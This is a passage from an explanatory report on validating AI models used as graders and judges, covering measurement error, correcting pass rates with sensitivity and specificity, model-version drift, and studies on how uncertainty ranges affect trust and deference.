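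Three other models then relabeled the outputs and counted only false statements that an agent asserted as its own. The increase of 26.5 percentage points became a decrease of 2, which could be due to chance. Rodrigues withdrew an earlier published claim that errors spread this way. The original score clearly did not measure what its name suggested, although nobody had yet checked the new labels against human ones, and later trials gave mixed results.

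Evidence about scoring also has to fit the decision the scores will inform. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) separates three kinds of agreement with human scores: whether the averages match, how close the scores for each paper are, and whether both put the papers in the same order. A committee that gives prizes to the ten best essays mainly needs the right order, while a college with a cutoff of 50 needs accurate individual marks near 50.

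### What is different about models

*Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) expects scores from language models to need different and possibly more validity evidence than scores from older programs, which work from features of the text. One reason is that companies replace their models. Evidence about Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have misled a school that moved to Sonnet 4.6, which gave the same Brazilian essays 133 fewer points on average.

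Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt, so Zhu recommends scoring the same answers with several versions of the instructions. Repeating one version only measures the randomness in how the model picks its words. Three versions are too few to estimate the effect of wording precisely. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) calls for evidence from repeated runs, different models, different cutoffs and cases where scoring failed, because good performance on one dataset is not enough.

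Every copy of a model also makes the same errors. Suppose 25 teachers mark a district's essays, and their severity varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. Their differences mostly cancel out, so the district's average will typically be off by about 1 point. If the district replaces them with a model that is 5 points too harsh, every student loses 5 points. This is fairer in one way, because a student's score no longer depends on who marks the essay, but more students fall below a fixed cutoff. And if the model undervalues an unusual kind of good essay, a student who writes one will lose marks in every classroom.

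### How far apart two scores must be

The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the random error in a score:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

If the marks have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.84, the standard error is 10 × √0.16, or 4 points. A 95% range around a mark of 70 runs from about 62 to 78. Comparing two students involves two errors, so the standard error of the difference is 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points. Two marks must therefore differ by about 1.96 × 5.7, or 11 points, before a school can tell the students apart at the 95% level. A ranking would put a student with 74 above one with 66, but their essays might be equally good.

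This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, follow a bell curve and are equally large across the scale. It is often more useful than the reliability coefficient alone, which depends on how much the students differ. In a class with a standard deviation of 5, the same 4-point error would give a reliability of only 0.36, even though the model is just as precise. For this reason Zhu criticizes a paper for treating any reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't judge.

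However, the standard error covers only the kinds of error that the reliability coefficient measured. A coefficient from repeated requests leaves out harshness and the effect of wording, and one from the consistency of a checklist may not describe the judge at all. For Zhu's science answers, the coefficient on the correct verdicts was 0.52 and the standard deviation of the totals was 2.16. The formula gives an error of about 1.5 points out of 10, although those verdicts contain no marking errors.

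### Statistics that seem to describe the judge

That coefficient comes from classical test theory, which treats each score as a true score plus random error. Zhu also tests two related statistics that a school might use to check how often a judge's pass-or-fail decisions are right. In that experiment, the decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time, depending on whether the pass mark was four, five, six or seven of the ten checklist items.

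One of the statistics, the dependability index, ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 for the same decisions. Even for the correct verdicts, where every decision is right by definition, it was only 0.54 to 0.68. The index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, so it does not measure the share of decisions that are right. The other statistic, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, was 0.75 to 0.85 for the correct verdicts. It reflects the chance that a different set of ten checklist items would have changed the result, which helps in assessing the checklist but not much in assessing the judge.

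These statistics are attractive because nobody has to supply correct answers, but like the checklist coefficient, they can't isolate the judge's errors. Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly gives credit and how often it wrongly withholds it. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave credit for 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and overlooked only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the model's 85 errors, so a team could start by rewriting those lines.

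Zhu tested only one model, on 210 artificial answers, and left out 30 of them because the judge's output was unreadable. At a pass mark of five, the judge was right on 93% of the rest. If the unreadable outputs count as wrong, that falls to 80%, so anyone reporting a validation should explain how they handled such cases.

### Correcting a pass rate

When a judge only passes or fails work, two figures describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of work deserving a pass that it passes, and specificity is the share of work deserving a fail that it fails. With both figures, a school can estimate how many essays really deserved to pass:

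true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 60% of essays, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The share that deserve to pass is then 0.20 / 0.55, or about 36%. Out of 1,000 essays, that is about 364. The judge passes 95% of those, about 346, and wrongly passes 40% of the other 636, about 254, for a total of 600, which matches the 60% pass rate.

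The correction applies to the group and can't identify which 254 passes were wrong. Errors in opposite directions can leave the overall rate nearly right. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) gave 24 wrong verdicts, 8 yes and 16 no, but its overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points.

The formula comes from medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for model judges, together with a confidence interval, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The interval matters because a school has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human-marked essays. If it used 100 essays that deserved a pass and 100 that didn't, and the judge then marked 1,000 others, the 95% interval around the 36% would run from about 23% to 49%.

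The school could get a more precise estimate without the model. If people marked 200 essays chosen at random and 36% passed, the interval would run from about 30% to 43%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. They found that human judgments alone gave a more precise estimate than any of the corrected judges for the same number of human labels. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, a corrected judge could be more precise than human judgments alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes methods that can get more precision from the same labels.

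The correction becomes useless when the judge is close to guessing, because sensitivity and specificity then add up to about 1 and the formula divides by nearly zero. Too few labels can also make it useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the error rates for a set of films was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

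The correction also fails when the marked sample is unlike the real cases. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the share of good essays changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. But suppose students learn to write weak essays that the judge passes, and its specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.50. The pass rate rises to about 66%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 48%, although the true rate is still 36%.

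Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse failure with real data. On a set of biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large, acting as judge, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so one set of error rates could not fit both. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

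A school that compares pass rates between two courses should therefore measure the judge's errors in each course. Users of the correction often have to assume the errors are the same everywhere. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied error rates from 164 labeled pairs of items to 65,704 pairs and lists this assumption as a limitation.

### Whether a range reduces deference

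If a school prints "62 to 78" next to a mark of 70, readers can see how imprecise the mark is. But experiments suggest that such ranges have little effect on trust and can make readers defer to the score more.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave people short texts containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Some people also saw a range, and others read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Across four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. Halving or doubling the range made little difference. In a fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, a range made readers see the unemployment rate as less certain but did not clearly change their trust in it.

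Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Everyone read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. Only the caveat clearly reduced trust in the people who had produced the number. Individual reactions can differ more than these averages suggest. In earlier studies covered by *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% took it as the opposite.

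Those experiments measured trust. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 experiments, with 17,615 people, that measured deference. Participants made a forecast, such as the total points in a football game, and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a person. Half or more also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In most experiments, participants then chose which forecast to submit for a possible bonus.

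In the sports experiments, adding a range made people choose the adviser's forecast about 3 percentage points more often. The increase was about 6 points when participants guessed other people's preferences, whether the adviser gave a 75% or a 95% range. Even when the adviser's forecasts were random numbers, people chose them 35.4% of the time with a range and 31.1% without.

The effect was strongest among people whose own forecast fell outside the range. In an experiment on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, adding a range raised their weight of advice from 0.49 to 0.56, but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.37 among people whose forecast fell inside it. If teachers react the same way, a teacher who would give an essay 60 will move further toward a model's 80 if the score comes with a range of 72 to 88. That helps if the model is accurate, but a range based only on random error doesn't account for the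 model's leniency, so it can push the teacher further toward a mark that is too high. A school should still show the range, because it helps readers see which differences between students are too small to matter, but the school can't count on it to reduce deference.

### Requirements for each type of score

A judge score that affects individual students should come with the exact model version and prompt, the average difference from human marks, and a standard error that accounts for changes in wording. If there is a pass mark, the school also needs sensitivity and specificity, with intervals. The people who mark the comparison essays must not see the model's marks before giving their own. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labeling form displayed the judge's verdict, which could have biased the human labels toward it. The school should repeat the test when the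 model, the prompt or the kind of essay changes, and also after students have had time to learn what raises the model's scores.

For a rubric, the school needs an error rate for each criterion. Suppose a judge is wrong about spelling and evidence 2% of the time each, and about the soundness of an argument 20% of the time. Its average error rate is only 8%, but if soundness carries half the weight, half of the total score depends on the criterion the judge gets wrong most often. Accuracy studies can't determine what the weights should be, so the school should say who chose them and whether other reasonable weights would change who passes.

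Validating a confidence figure requires a definition of a correct answer and a record of how often the model was right when it gave that figure. The record has to be fairly long. A model that is right 90% of the time will usually get between 84 and 96 of 100 answers right, so 100 answers are too few to reliably distinguish 90% accuracy from 85%.

These requirements can be lighter for feedback on a draft than for a final grade. Many teachers already make a similar distinction. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* describes Tian and colleagues' study of 19 teachers who used AI in assessment. Over half used it to assess work in progress. The teachers valued its written comments but distrusted its scores for final grades.

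### Cost, missing answers and badges

Validation is expensive, and *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* warns that an off-the-shelf model may therefore save less money than its users hope. A teacher with 60 essays would do better to mark them than to mark 200 others to test a model. The policy would therefore favor exam boards and large school systems. Small schools could rely on their results, but Fiedler's comparison shows that error rates measured elsewhere can be badly misleading. Small schools could also run smaller checks themselves, since Sunkavalli usually needed only 20 essays to detect a change in severity between two versions of a model.

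Sometimes there is no good standard to test against. On the Durham physics essays, the reliability of a single human marker was about 0.035. By the usual formula, a school would need to average the marks of about 110 people to reach a reliability of 0.8. Neither a model nor another person could pass a test based on the marks of only one or two people. A school that applied the rule consistently would also stop ranking students by human marks on essays like these, though few schools would accept that.

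A validated score could also gain unearned authority. Kane's approach ties evidence to a particular use, but a "validated" label on a screen usually leaves out that use, so people may use the score for decisions that nobody has tested it for. Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* describes a "validity scorecard" that sums up the evidence for each claim about a test. The scorecard is more informative than a label, but busy readers may trust it, like the score itself, without looking at the studies behind it.

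Publishing the model's record may not solve this. In three of their experiments, Gaertig and Simmons showed some people how the adviser had done on earlier games. In one, where participants had little other information about typical results, seeing the record made people choose a good model's forecasts 9 percentage points more often. In the next, it made people choose them 5 points less often, and in the third it reduced the use of random advice by 4 points. In a later experiment where everyone saw the record, people followed good advice 8 points more often than random advice, but they still chose the random advice about a quarter of the time or more.
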